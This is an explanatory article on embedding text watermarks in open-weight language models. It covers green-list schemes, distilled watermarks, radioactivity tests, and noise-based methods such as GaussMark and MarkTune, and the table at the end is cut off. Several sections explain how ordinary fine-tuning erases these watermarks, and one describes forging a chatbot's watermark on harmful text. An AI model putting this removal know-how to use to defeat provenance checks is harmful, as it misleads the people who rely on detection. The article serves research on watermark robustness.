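# Whether text watermarks can be embedded in open-weight language models and survive fine-tuning

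## Why must a watermark for an open-weight model be in the weights?

A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets the holder of a secret key recognise text that a language model wrote. The pattern is in the choice of words, so it remains when someone copies and pastes the text, unlike a file's metadata. In most schemes, the software that runs the model adds the watermark by biasing the choice of each word. This works when a company keeps the model on its own servers. But anyone can download, run and change the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model, and its publisher cannot rely on other people's software to add the watermark. Since 2023, researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark into the weights themselves. People who download a model often train it further, however, which changes the weights and may remove the watermark.

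### From logits to words

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, chosen from a fixed vocabulary that typically has 50,000 entries or more. At each step, the network processes the text so far and computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%.

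The sampler, a short piece of ordinary code outside the network, then picks a token. It usually draws at random according to the probabilities, but it can instead pick the most likely token each time. The new token is added to the text, and the cycle starts again. The weights determine the logits but not how the sampler uses them.

### The green list

A sampling-time watermark changes how the sampler picks the next token but leaves the weights unchanged. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced the scheme that most later work builds on, often called KGW after its first three authors. Before each new token, the sampler feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, whose output looks random but is always the same for the same input. That output seeds a random number generator, which picks a fraction γ of the vocabulary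 as the "green list". The sampler then adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, applies the softmax and draws as usual.

Suppose that in the toy example only the third token is green and δ is 2. The logits become 2, 1 and 2, and the third token's probability rises from 9% to 42%. The other two remain possible. Kirchenbauer and colleagues began with a harsher version that banned all tokens off the green list, but this would sometimes forbid "Obama" after "Barack", where it is almost certain to be the right word. A bonus has little effect in such cases. If the logits were 10, 1 and 0, adding 2 to the last would still leave the first token above 99.9%. The watermark therefore accumulates where the model has several good ways to continue and nearly vanishes where the next word is almost certain, as in a famous quotation or a stock line of code.

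To test a text, the key holder needs neither the model nor the prompt. A short program goes through the text, hashes each token with the key to rebuild the green list for the next one, and counts how many tokens G out of T fall on their lists. The test statistic is the distance from the expected count, in standard deviations:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

When γ = 0.25, a writer who doesn't know the key picks a green token a quarter of the time. An unmarked text of 200 tokens therefore has about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 6.1. If the program counts 80 green tokens, z is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Unmarked text would score that high about 5 times in 10 million.

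A strong watermark can be detected in much shorter texts. One sample from Kirchenbauer and colleagues has 36 tokens, of which about 9 would be green by chance. In fact 28 are green, which would happen by chance about 6 times in 100 trillion. In a larger test, they generated 200-token passages with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, with half the vocabulary green and δ = 2. The detection threshold was z = 4, which takes about 128 green tokens. The passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and 98.4% of them passed the threshold. Most of those that failed left the model little choice of wording, typically where it was reproducing memorised text.

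### Reading the numbers

The "5 in 10 million" above is a p-value, the chance that unmarked text would score at least as high on the watermark test. This differs from the chance that a person wrote the text, which also depends on how common marked text is among the texts being tested. The p-values of unmarked texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their median is 0.5. A median near 0.5 for text from a supposedly watermarked model therefore means that the watermark is gone.

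The calculation also assumes that each token has an independent chance of being green, which isn't true when text repeats. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written biography that uses the full name forty times contains forty green tokens because of one coincidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated pair only once.

Studies that compare watermarks often report a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate. The tester picks the threshold that wrongly flags, say, 5% of unmarked texts, then measures the share of marked texts it catches. In the 200-token example, the threshold is roughly 60 green tokens for a 5% false positive rate and roughly 64 for a 1% rate. A threshold of z = 4 is roughly 75 green tokens and wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. The tolerable rate depends on the use, since a teacher who ran a test with a 5% rate on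 1,000 honest essays would wrongly accuse about 50 students.

At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that ignores the text and flags one document in twenty at random will flag about 5% of watermarked documents by chance. A watermark with a detection rate of 8% after some change to the model is therefore barely detectable.

Detection depends as much on the length of the text as on the threshold. Suppose a damaged watermark gives 27% green tokens where chance gives 25%. In 200 tokens, that is 54 green tokens instead of the expected 50, a z-score of 0.65, which is too low for any sensible test to detect. In 20,000 tokens, it is 5,400 instead of 5,000, and the z-score is 6.5. A watermark can therefore be too weak to detect in a single essay but still be detectable in the pooled output of a whole website. A claim that a watermark "survives" means little without the length of the texts.

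### What open weights change

Two other sampling-time schemes from 2023 recur in the research on open models. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes Scott Aaronson's scheme, which hashes the last few tokens into a secret score r between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead take the scores from a long secret list with one entry per position in the text. Their detector searches for the best alignment between the text and the list, which helps it handle inserted or deleted words.

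All three schemes work in the sampler, and anyone who downloads the weights can choose their own sampler. Their computer calculates the model's probabilities before any bonus or secret score is applied, and can sample from them directly. The publisher could ship a watermarking sampler with the weights, but a user who loaded the model into another program would unknowingly produce unmarked text. A user who wanted to avoid the watermark would only have to switch it off.

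So the watermark has to be in the model's probabilities already. A weight-embedded watermark uses a secret key to change the original weights so that ordinary sampling from the new model produces text the key holder can recognise. This is harder than using a green list in the sampler, where exact code looks up a new list at every step. Without that code, the weights themselves have to make the right tokens more likely in the right places, on any subject, without making the prose worse. Marks that only prove who owns a model, such as a secret prompt that triggers a prearranged reply, serve a different purpose. They can expose a stolen copy but leave no trace in the copy's ordinary text.

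The EU's AI Act has required providers of AI systems that generate text to mark it in machine-readable form since 2 August 2026 (since 2 December for systems already on the market before August), according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The duty covers open-source systems but not models published only as weights. The Commission only encourages providers of those models to build marking in, in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026).

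### Changes to the text and changes to the model

Text watermarks have always needed robustness to edits, which is the ability to survive changes to the text such as word swaps, cuts or paraphrasing. The green list withstands word swaps fairly well. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a bad case for the strict version, in which half the vocabulary is green and an attacker who knows all the lists alters 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. Each altered token can be off its own green list and, because it seeds the next list, can put the next token off its list too. At worst, 400 tokens are off their lists and 600 are still green, where chance would give 500, so the z-score is still about 6.3. Removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens.

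Open weights expose a watermark to a second kind of damage, because people can change the model as well as edit its text. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "durability" for how well a mark stays detectable in a model's output after someone changes the weights. Durability is independent of resistance to text editing, so a mark might survive heavy editing of any one text and still vanish from everything the model writes after a few hours of further training. An editor also has to work on each text separately, while a single change to the weights affects every later text, including those generated by anyone else who downloads the altered copy.

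The usual ways to change a model's weights are these:

- Full fine-tuning continues the training on new data and updates all the weights.
- LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a cheaper form of fine-tuning that trains small low-rank additions to the weights and leaves the originals alone.
- Quantization stores the weights at lower precision, often 8 or 4 bits each, so that the model fits on smaller hardware.
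- Pruning sets some of the weights to zero to save memory.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one.

Fine-tuning may be the hardest of these changes for a watermark to survive. People who quantize or prune a model want it to behave as before, and many of the methods explicitly minimise the difference from the original, so a watermark that is part of the model's behaviour may survive. Fine-tuning, however, is meant to change behaviour. If the new training text is unmarked, as human-written text is, every training step pushes the model towards predicting unmarked text. Merging two descendants of the same watermarked model may preserve the watermark, since both may still carry it, whereas merging in the unmarked original dilutes it.

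Most people who modify open-weight models want something unrelated to the watermark, such as a model that knows medical vocabulary, follows instructions or runs on a laptop. Gloaguen and colleagues counted almost 200,000 modified models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, with more than 200 million downloads in total. If such routine changes removed the watermark, it would be missing from a large part of the text people generate with open models, even if nobody ever attacked it.

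Deliberate removal is a harder test than routine fine-tuning. An attacker can read the paper that describes the watermark, choose the change that damages it most, and try different settings if the first attempt fails. The only real constraints are that the model should still be good afterwards and that removing the watermark should cost less than training a comparable model from scratch. A watermark that survives routine fine-tuning could still fail this test, but one that routine fine-tuning erases will almost certainly fail it, because an attacker can fine-tune the model too.

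Forgery matters less for open models than for closed ones. An outsider who learns to imitate the watermark of a company's private chatbot can write something vile and make the company look responsible. Gloaguen and colleagues don't count this as a fundamental problem for open models, because anyone who has the weights can break the model's safety training and have it write the vile text with a genuine watermark. A watermark in such text is evidence that the model or one of its descendants produced the words, but it doesn't identify the person who used the model.

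## Can a model learn a watermark through training?

A green list follows a fixed rule, so the same part of the vocabulary always gets a bonus for a given key and previous token. A network might learn to imitate that rule from examples without being given the key. In December 2023, Gu and colleagues tested this and found that ordinary training can teach a model the simpler watermarks, but that a smaller amount of further ordinary training makes the model lose them.

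### Two ways to distil a watermark

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In watermark distillation, the teacher uses a watermarking sampler, and the student has to produce similar text with an ordinary sampler.

One method, logit-based distillation, compares probabilities. The researchers run the teacher on ordinary text and apply the watermark at every position, which gives a watermarked probability for each possible next token. They then adjust the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to these. The measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a teacher distribution P and a student distribution Q, it is a sum over every token v in the vocabulary:

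KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(v) log(P(v) / Q(v))

The training loss adds up this divergence over all positions t in a text and averages the result over all texts:

logit loss = mean over texts of Σₜ KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ)

In the three-token example from the previous section, the unmarked probabilities were 67%, 24% and 9%, and a bonus for the third token changed them to 42%, 16% and 42%. A student that starts as a copy of the unmarked model has a divergence of 0.39 at that position. Training reduces this divergence by raising the third token's probability in that context. The training text can be unmarked human writing, since the loss is computed from the teacher's probabilities and not from the word that came next. But the teacher and student must share a vocabulary.

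The other method, sampling-based distillation, needs only the teacher's text. The teacher first writes a large amount of watermarked text, and the student then trains on it with the usual loss for language models, where xₜ is the token at position t:

sampling loss = mean over texts of Σₜ −log Q(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Green tokens are unusually common in this text, so the student learns to make them more likely. Generating the text takes extra computation, but the student can have a different vocabulary and the teacher can be a private model. Training on watermarked text also makes forgery possible. Gu and colleagues trained a less cautious model on a watermarked chatbot's answers, and it then gave harmful answers that carried the chatbot's watermark, with a median p-value of 0.002.

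In the main experiments, teacher and student were both Llama 2 7B, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion parameters. Logit distillation ran for 5,000 steps, each on 64 passages of 512 tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. This training covered about 164 million tokens and took six hours on four data-centre GPUs. Sampling distillation used the same number of tokens, in 640,000 passages that the teacher had generated. The researchers prompted each student with the openings of 5,000 news articles, generated 200 tokens from each opening with ordinary sampling, and computed the median p-value.

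### What the students learned

The table gives the median p-values for the green-list scheme and Aaronson's scheme. The green lists cover a quarter of the vocabulary. Unmarked text has a median p-value of 0.5.

| Watermark | In the sampler | After logit distillation | After sampling distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One green list for all contexts, δ = 2 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Green list from one previous token, δ = 2 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ |
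| Green list from one previous token, δ = 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 | 0.02 |
| Green list from two previous tokens, δ = 2 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Aaronson, two previous tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Aaronson, three previous tokens | 5 × 10⁻⁷³ | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Aaronson, four previous tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁷² | 0.4 | 0.3 |

With δ = 2 and a green list that depends on one previous token, the watermarking sampler produces roughly 108 green tokens out of 200, the logit-distilled student 87 and the sampling-distilled student 81, compared with 50 expected by chance. The gap between the sampler and the logit-distilled student is modest in green tokens, even though their p-values are far apart (4 × 10⁻¹⁸ and 7 × 10⁻⁹). All three watermarks are easy to detect in a text of a few paragraphs.

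The learned watermark also remained detectable in conditions not covered in training. More conservative sampler settings made it stronger. When the logit-distilled student always picked its most likely token, the median p-value fell to 10⁻¹². On Wikipedia articles and scientific papers, the median p-value stayed below one in a million. Random edits to 20–30% of the tokens in a text did not remove the watermark.

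With two previous tokens, however, the students learned very little. A p-value of 0.1 corresponds to about 58 green tokens, which a detector can't reliably tell from chance. When Gu and colleagues trained the logit-distilled student five times as long, on more data, the median p-value fell to 0.012. Even then, a test with a 1% false positive rate would miss more than half of the texts.

### Why subtler watermarks are harder to learn

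The difficulty depends mainly on how many separate lists the student has to learn. If one green list applies everywhere, the student only has to favour the same quarter of the vocabulary, and distillation matches the sampler. But always favouring the same words distorts the text consistently, so designers prefer lists that change with the context. When the list depends on the previous token, Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 lists. Common tokens occur many thousands of times in 164 million tokens of training text, which is enough for the student to learn a good part of their lists.

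Two previous tokens can form about a billion pairs, and most of them never occur in the training text. The hash function is also designed to give similar contexts unrelated lists, so the student has no obvious pattern to generalise from. In this experiment, the software adds the two tokens' ID numbers before hashing, so all pairs with the same sum share a list and there are only about 64,000 lists. To use this shortcut, a student would have to work out the ID numbers and the addition from the text alone, and there is no sign in the results that it did.

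A smaller bonus also makes the watermark harder to learn. With δ = 1, each list changes the probabilities less, so the watermark would be weaker even if the student copied it perfectly. Splitting the training text between two keys also makes learning harder. In sampling distillation, the p-value for the one-token green list rose from 8 × 10⁻⁷ with one key to 0.01 and 0.03 with two.

More training helps the model learn the watermark in every case. When Gu and colleagues increased the amount from 5 million to 164 million tokens, the p-values fell with no sign of levelling off. The subtler watermarks may therefore be learnable with much more training.

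A watermark also affects the quality of the writing. A common measure is perplexity, which is how poorly a reference model, here the larger Llama 2 13B, predicts a text. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. Text from the unmodified model has a perplexity of 11.8. The one-token green list with δ = 2 raises it to 16.5 when the sampler applies it, 17.6 after logit distillation and 19.2 after sampling distillation, so most of the increase comes from the watermark itself rather than from learning it. With δ = 1, logit distillation gives 13.1, but the watermark is much harder to detect.

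Low perplexity can also be misleading, because repetitive text is easy to predict. When the sampler uses Aaronson's scheme with two previous tokens, the text has a perplexity of only 6.5, but about a third of the three-token sequences in a typical passage are repeats.

The one-token green list raised perplexity much more in Pythia 1.4B, a smaller student trained on Llama 2's text, from 26.4 to 56. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) reports that distilling a green list into a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, raised perplexity by only 0.9 to 1.9 and changed scores on three standard benchmarks by no more than about two percentage points.

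### What further training did

Gu and colleagues found that fine-tuning removed the learned watermarks from three logit-distilled models. The models had learned their watermarks well. One used the one-token green list with δ = 2, one used Aaronson's scheme with two previous tokens, and one used the easiest version of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme. The researchers trained all three further on OpenWebText, with the ordinary loss and no teacher, for up to 2,500 steps of 32 passages, each 512 tokens long. This came to about 41 million tokens, a quarter of the number used to embed the watermarks. The researchers saved a copy of each model every 500 steps and tested its 200-token completions as before.

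Nobody had designed this training to attack a watermark. It used text from the same collection as the distillation and the same maximum learning rate, which limits how far each step moves the weights. The likely explanation is that the watermark makes the model slightly worse at predicting human writing. In the three-token example, the model gives the third token a 42% probability when people use it 9% of the time. Ordinary training penalizes that error at every such position and so corrects it. The student had kept its watermark only because distillation kept training it to match the watermarked teacher.

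Watermarks also weakened in later tests on other models. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), the detection rate for distilled green lists fell to 17–19%, at a 1% false positive rate, after 1,000 training steps on the same collection. *OpenStamp* (2026) reports weakening in every watermark tested.

Gu and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning as an open problem, but argued that some models may not need it. Their example was chat models that a publisher has already trained to follow instructions, which they considered unlikely to be fine-tuned further. Such a model could carry a distilled watermark that most users would never disturb. This is reasonable for people who only run the chat model they download. But chat models can also be adapted. The experiments in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, for example, include German, French and mathematics versions of Llama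 3.1 8B Instruct. And someone who wants to remove the watermark can fine-tune a chat model as easily as any other.

In *Learning to Watermark LLM-generated Text via Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yao and Liu (2024) trained a model and a detector network together to embed a watermark in the model's weights, rewarding the model for text that the detector recognised. They did not test further fine-tuning and called it "unclear" whether an old detector would work on new weights.

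Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WAPITI*, watermarked models that had already been fine-tuned by adding the weight changes that distilling the watermark makes in the base model. When they trained the resulting mathematics and question-answering models on OpenWebText, both the watermark and the fine-tuned skill declined sharply within 400 steps. They count this as a defence, because an attacker who removed the watermark this way would also ruin the model. The defence is weak because general web text may well erode a mathematical skill whether or not the model has a watermark, and an attacker could mix mathematics into the training data to preserve that skill.

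### Traces of someone else's watermark

A model can also pick up a watermark by accident. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes a scenario in which Alice runs a chatbot with a watermarking sampler, Bob trains his own model on some of its answers, and Alice wants to find out whether he did. The paper uses "radioactivity" to mean the detectable trace that watermarked text leaves in a model trained on it.

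In their experiment, Alice's model was the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with a green list that depended on the two previous tokens and a bonus of δ = 3. The model generated 100,000 instructions with answers, totaling about 14 million tokens. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of Bob's model, Llama 1 7B, on datasets of the same size, in which between 0% and 100% of the text was watermarked.

Counting green tokens in text from Bob's model works poorly as a test, because the model can have learned the green lists only for token pairs that occurred in Alice's text, and most of what it writes contains other pairs. If Alice can run the model herself, as she can when Bob publishes the weights, she can instead use what Sander and colleagues call "reading mode". She feeds her own watermarked text through the model, records which token it predicts at each position, and checks whether that token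 is on the green list for the two tokens before it. Her text supplies the contexts in which a trace is most likely, and she can collect hundreds of thousands of predictions.

Feeding in watermarked text can cause false alarms, because a model may copy what it has just read. Suppose Alice's text contains "The weather is nice" twice, and "nice" is green after "weather is". At the second "weather is", almost any model will predict "nice", whether or not it trained on Alice's text. The test therefore skips any prediction that follows a pair of tokens seen earlier in the passage. It also counts each combination of token pair and prediction only once in the whole test. For a Bob model that had never trained on watermarked text, the average p-value in reading mode should have been 0.5. It was 0.05 when the researchers only counted each combination once, and 0.46 when they also skipped predictions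 after repeated pairs.

When 5% of Bob's training text was watermarked, reading mode gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵ from 225,000 scored tokens, and Alice didn't need to know which of her answers he had used. If she did know, 1% watermarked text was enough for a p-value below 10⁻³⁰. If she could only question Bob's model through its public interface, about 10% of his training text had to be watermarked, and the test scored 600,000 tokens from around 10,000 answers.

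The trace was also weaker when more previous tokens determined the green list, much as in distillation. When all the training text was watermarked, the average p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁴ for one previous token, 10⁻¹⁰ for two and 0.04 for four. Sander and colleagues give the same explanation, that longer contexts repeat less often in the training text and there are far more of them to learn.

They also tested whether Bob could remove the traces of the watermark from his model. After training it on data that was 10% watermarked, they fine-tuned it again with the same settings on OASST1, a collection of conversations written by people. The average p-value in reading mode rose from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, so the second round removed much of the evidence, but what remained was still far stronger than chance would explain.

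This result may be compatible with the disappearance that Gu and colleagues observed, because the two tests had very different sensitivity. With 225,000 tokens and lists that cover a quarter of the vocabulary, a p-value of 10⁻⁵ requires only about 25.4% green tokens, compared with the 25% expected by chance. In a 200-token text, that difference is less than one green token. A watermark that faded to this level could look absent in the completions that Gu and colleagues tested, so their fine-tuned models may have kept a trace of it.

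Several later projects use radioactivity to investigate training data. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) applies it to models that may have trained on test questions. In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) apply it to models that learned from another model's written reasoning. In *Radioactive Feedback*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) passed on a detectable pattern of behaviour through reward scores alone, without any text from the teacher.

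All of these tests examine a suspect model to find out what it learned from. A teacher with an essay, or a website with a suspicious review, has only one short text and no model to test. The trace is of little use to them. Sander and colleagues describe it as "a weak signal hardly detectable in plain output text", and they note in their conclusion that their method may not reveal when someone has used Bob's model.

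## Can secret noise in the weights make a watermark that cannot be removed?

A distilled watermark starts as a rule in the sampler, which the weights are then trained to imitate. A publisher can avoid this training by adding random noise to some of the weights and keeping a record of the noise as the detection key. The noise makes some words slightly more likely and others less, and the key holder can look for that pattern in a text. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024) proved that an attacker who knows very little about ordinary text cannot remove such a watermark without ruining the model. The proof does not cover fine-tuning, because fine-tuning gives the attacker that knowledge.

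### Noise on every token

The last layer of a language model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and some models then add a constant called a bias. Christ and colleagues change only the biases, adding to each one a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ε. The effect resembles using a single green list for all contexts, except that each token has its own bonus or penalty. Adding 0.6 to a token's bias makes that token about 1.8 times as likely relative to a token whose bias is unchanged.

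To test a text, the key holder adds up the noise values of its distinct tokens. These values average zero in unmarked text, but tokens with high values are more common in text from the watermarked model.

In an idealised case, many tokens are equally good continuations at every step, and the model picks each one with probability proportional to e raised to its noise value. This shifts the bell curve of the chosen tokens' noise values up by ε² and leaves its width unchanged. At ε = 0.6, each token adds 0.36 on average, so a text with 100 distinct tokens scores about 36. Unmarked text of the same length scores about 0, with a standard deviation of 0.6 × √100, or 6. The watermarked text is six standard deviations above that, a score that about one in a billion unmarked texts would reach by chance. In general, T distinct tokens give a z-score of about ε√T.

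At ε = 0.3, the idealised z-score for 100 distinct tokens is 3, so a test with a 1% false positive rate would detect about 75% of texts. Real text gives a weaker signal because the next word is often nearly certain whatever the noise. Zhao, Wu and Block (2025), in *MarkTune*, tried the scheme on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and detected only 31% of 200-token texts at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.6 they detected 88%, but perplexity rose from 4.92 to 5.60.

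### What the theorem proves

Christ and colleagues define removal as a game. The publisher adds noise to the original biases and gives the result to an attacker, who returns an altered set of biases. The attacker wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark and the altered biases are still close to the original ones, with distance from the originals serving as a proxy for loss of quality.

With a vocabulary of n tokens, adding the noise moves the biases a distance of about ε√n. By the theorem, an attacker who ends up within about εn/√(log n) of the original has a negligible chance of winning. For a vocabulary of 50,000, that distance is roughly 60 times as far as the publisher moved the biases, ignoring constant factors.

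The watermark is hard to remove because an attacker doesn't know which direction to move the biases. The original and watermarked biases are two points in n-dimensional space, and the detector in effect draws a boundary between them, perpendicular to the line that joins them. An attacker who knew the original point could move the biases straight back across the boundary, a distance of only ε√n. An attacker who has to guess makes much slower progress, because a step in a random direction covers only about 1/√n of its length along that line. Crossing the boundary then takes about εn of total movement, which puts the biases so far from the original that the model's text is bad. The √(log n) in the theorem is a margin that makes a lucky guess very unlikely.

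A second theorem extends this from the biases to the text. It requires enough distinct tokens, enough positions where the model has several plausible continuations, and an attacker who changes only the biases of the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that an attacker who succeeded by changing other weights could use the resulting model to work out how to change the biases, but they leave a proof for later.

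The most important assumption is that, for an attacker who has seen the watermarked biases, the best guess of the original biases is the watermarked ones, with uncertainty spread equally in all directions. Christ and colleagues say that some limit on the attacker's knowledge is unavoidable, because someone who knew enough about good text could train a new model and ignore the watermarked one.

The researchers had two open models from Meta, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, write stories, essays and code of up to 300 tokens. When ε was at least 0.5, the detector identified at least 80% of the smaller model's responses. To simulate attempts to remove the watermark, the researchers added more random noise to the larger model's biases, with a standard deviation of 1, 2 or 5 times ε. Another language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, scored text quality out of 100 and gave unwatermarked text an average of about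 60.

- With noise of 1 × ε, detection stayed above 80% when ε was 0.6 or more.
- With noise of 2 × ε, quality reached zero at ε = 1, and the detector still caught at least half of the responses.
- With noise of 5 × ε, quality was close to zero for any ε of 0.6 or more. Detection mostly failed too, because the model repeated itself so much that most responses had fewer than 20 distinct tokens.

These results fit the theorem, but the geometry already implies that random noise would fail as an attack. Random noise has almost no component in the secret direction, so it ruins the text long before it cancels the watermark. Christ and colleagues did not test fine-tuning, which doesn't change the weights at random.

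### Why ordinary training finds the secret direction

Fine-tuning on ordinary text should push the biases back towards their original values, much as it removed the distilled watermarks. This is an inference from the usual training loss, not a result from the paper. At each position, the gradient of the loss with respect to a token's bias is the probability the model gives that token, minus 1 if the token comes next. The average gradient over a text is therefore the model's average probability for the token minus the token's frequency in that text. Training moves the bias in the opposite direction to the gradient, so it lowers the bias of any token that the model predicts too often.

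Suppose that a token makes up 0.10% of ordinary text, that the original model predicted it about that often, and that the noise has raised its average probability to 0.15%. Over a million tokens of text, the model's probabilities imply 1,500 occurrences, but the token occurs 1,000 times. Chance variation in that count is only about 3%, far too little to explain the difference. Training lowers the token's bias and raises the biases of tokens that the noise made too rare. Together, these corrections move the watermarked biases back towards their original values, even if whoever trains the model doesn't have the key or know that there is a watermark.

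This argument does not disprove the theorem, but a large sample of ordinary text is enough to break its assumption about the attacker's knowledge. Christ and colleagues are right that an attacker with unlimited knowledge of good text could train a new model. However, that takes a vast amount of text and computing power, whereas estimating some 50,000 biases takes perhaps a few million tokens. Most people who fine-tune a model have more than enough data to reveal the noise, though far too little to build their own model.

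The correction can also come from the weights of the last layer, without any change to the biases. That layer multiplies thousands of inputs by separate weights for each token, so small changes to many of those weights can add up to the same shift in the token's logit. When Gloaguen and colleagues trained all the weights of a model with this watermark on web text, the detection rate fell from 98% to 24% within 500 steps.

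They also raise the simpler objection that no prominent open-weight model has biases in its last layer. A publisher would have to add them just to carry the watermark, and a user could remove it by setting them back to zero. The attacker doesn't need to estimate the original biases, because they are all zero, and resetting them restores the unwatermarked model exactly.

### GaussMark

A watermark is harder to switch off if the noise is in weights that the model needs. In *GaussMark*, Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari (2025) add it to one large matrix in a feedforward block, which transforms the internal representation of each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, they add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.017 to 58 million weights in that matrix. They also tried the last layer, but noise there was either almost undetectable or too damaging.

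A weight in the middle of the network doesn't belong to any one word, so the detector can't add up noise values token by token. It uses a gradient instead. For a given text, the key holder calculates how much a small increase in each weight of the matrix would raise the log-probability of that text under the original model. The result is a list of numbers g, one for each weight. If the watermarked model wrote the text, the text will tend to be one that the noise made more likely, so the noise ξ and the gradient g will tend to point the same way. The test statistic measures their alignment:

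ψ = (ξ · g) / (σ‖g‖)

Here ξ · g multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient.

The false positive rate of this test is exact. If the key had no influence on a text, the direction of the text's gradient is independent of the noise ξ. Because ξ is normally distributed with no preferred direction, its alignment with the gradient follows a standard normal distribution. A threshold of 1.645 therefore gives a false positive rate of 5%, regardless of the text's subject or style. Unlike the green-list test, this test doesn't require the tokens to be independent.

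However, the guarantee is an average over all the keys the publisher might have drawn. An open model has one key, and with that key the rate for a particular kind of writing could be somewhat higher or lower than 5%. The publisher can check this on human text before release.

A toy model shows how such small noise can be detectable. Replace the language model with one that outputs d numbers, each varying around its own mean with a standard deviation of 1, and let the weights be the means. The gradient g is then the output minus the original means. If the publisher has added noise ξ to the means, g is ξ plus the natural variation. Three steps give the expected score:

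1. The natural variation is unrelated to ξ and averages out of ξ · g, which leaves about σ²d.
2. Each entry of g has a variance of 1 + σ², so ‖g‖ is about √(d(1 + σ²)).
3. Dividing σ²d by σ√(d(1 + σ²)) gives ψ ≈ σ√d / √(1 + σ²).

With σ = 0.1 and d = 10,000, the score is about 10. The noise in each number is a tenth of the natural variation, too small to detect in any single number, but the detector combines all 10,000. Block and colleagues give a looser lower bound, with σ² in place of σ. This calculation describes a language model much less well, and too much noise can weaken detection, probably because the gradient predicts only the effect of small changes.

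Block and colleagues report almost no loss of quality. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 61.1% for the watermarked Llama 3.1 8B and 63.0% for the original. For Mistral 7B the figures were 43.2% and 42.9%, and for Phi-3.5-mini 85.5% and 84.2%. When GPT-4o compared answers from each watermarked model and its original, it chose the watermarked model's 45% to 50% of the time. These results somewhat overstate quality, because the researchers had searched many layers and noise levels for settings that did well on the same benchmarks.

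Detection requires both the key and the original weights, since the gradient is computed from the original model. The publisher of an open model would have to keep the original weights private, because anyone who had them could run the unwatermarked model, or subtract them from the published weights to recover the key. In practice, only the publisher, or someone the publisher trusts, could test a text. Detection does not require the prompt, which would rarely be available.

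In the main text, Block and colleagues test the watermark against inserted, deleted and substituted tokens and against translation into French and back, but not against fine-tuning. The argument about training applies here too, though less directly. In Llama 3.1 8B, the noise raised the average loss per token on web text from 2.17 to 2.23, and further training will tend to reverse that increase. Some of the noise may hardly affect the model's predictions, so training would do little to correct it, but that noise doesn't help the detector either, because it leaves no trace in the text.

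An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this. They gave Qwen3-4B-Base an unusually strong GaussMark watermark, which the detector found in 97.0% of 200-token texts at a 1% false positive rate. They then trained all the weights on web text with the ordinary loss. The detection rate fell to 88.8% after 200 steps and 72.6% after 1,000, while perplexity improved from 5.79 to 5.37. They describe the noise as "quality damage to be undone" by the training.

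### Training the model to strengthen the signal

Block and colleagues had suggested that a little training after adding the noise might give a better balance between quality and detection. MarkTune, which Block developed with Zhao and Wu, does this by rewarding the model for text with a high GaussMark score. It starts with weaker noise than GaussMark would normally use. The model then writes eight continuations of each prompt, the researchers score them with the key and the original weights, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the higher-scoring continuations more likely. The training maximises

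average ψ of the model's own texts − λ × (loss on human-written text)

where λ sets how much quality counts. For Qwen3-4B-Base, λ is 0.01 and the training takes about eight hours on four data-centre GPUs.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. Zhao and colleagues replace it with the loss on human text, because any watermark has to change the model, so the usual penalty would work directly against the reward. Their analysis of a simplified mathematical model suggests why a high watermark score is compatible with a low loss. Near a model that already predicts text well, a small change of size κ in the right direction raises the watermark score in proportion to κ, but the loss only in proportion to κ².

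The table compares the two methods on 200-token news continuations, with detection rates at a 1% false positive rate.

| Model | Watermark | Detection rate | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
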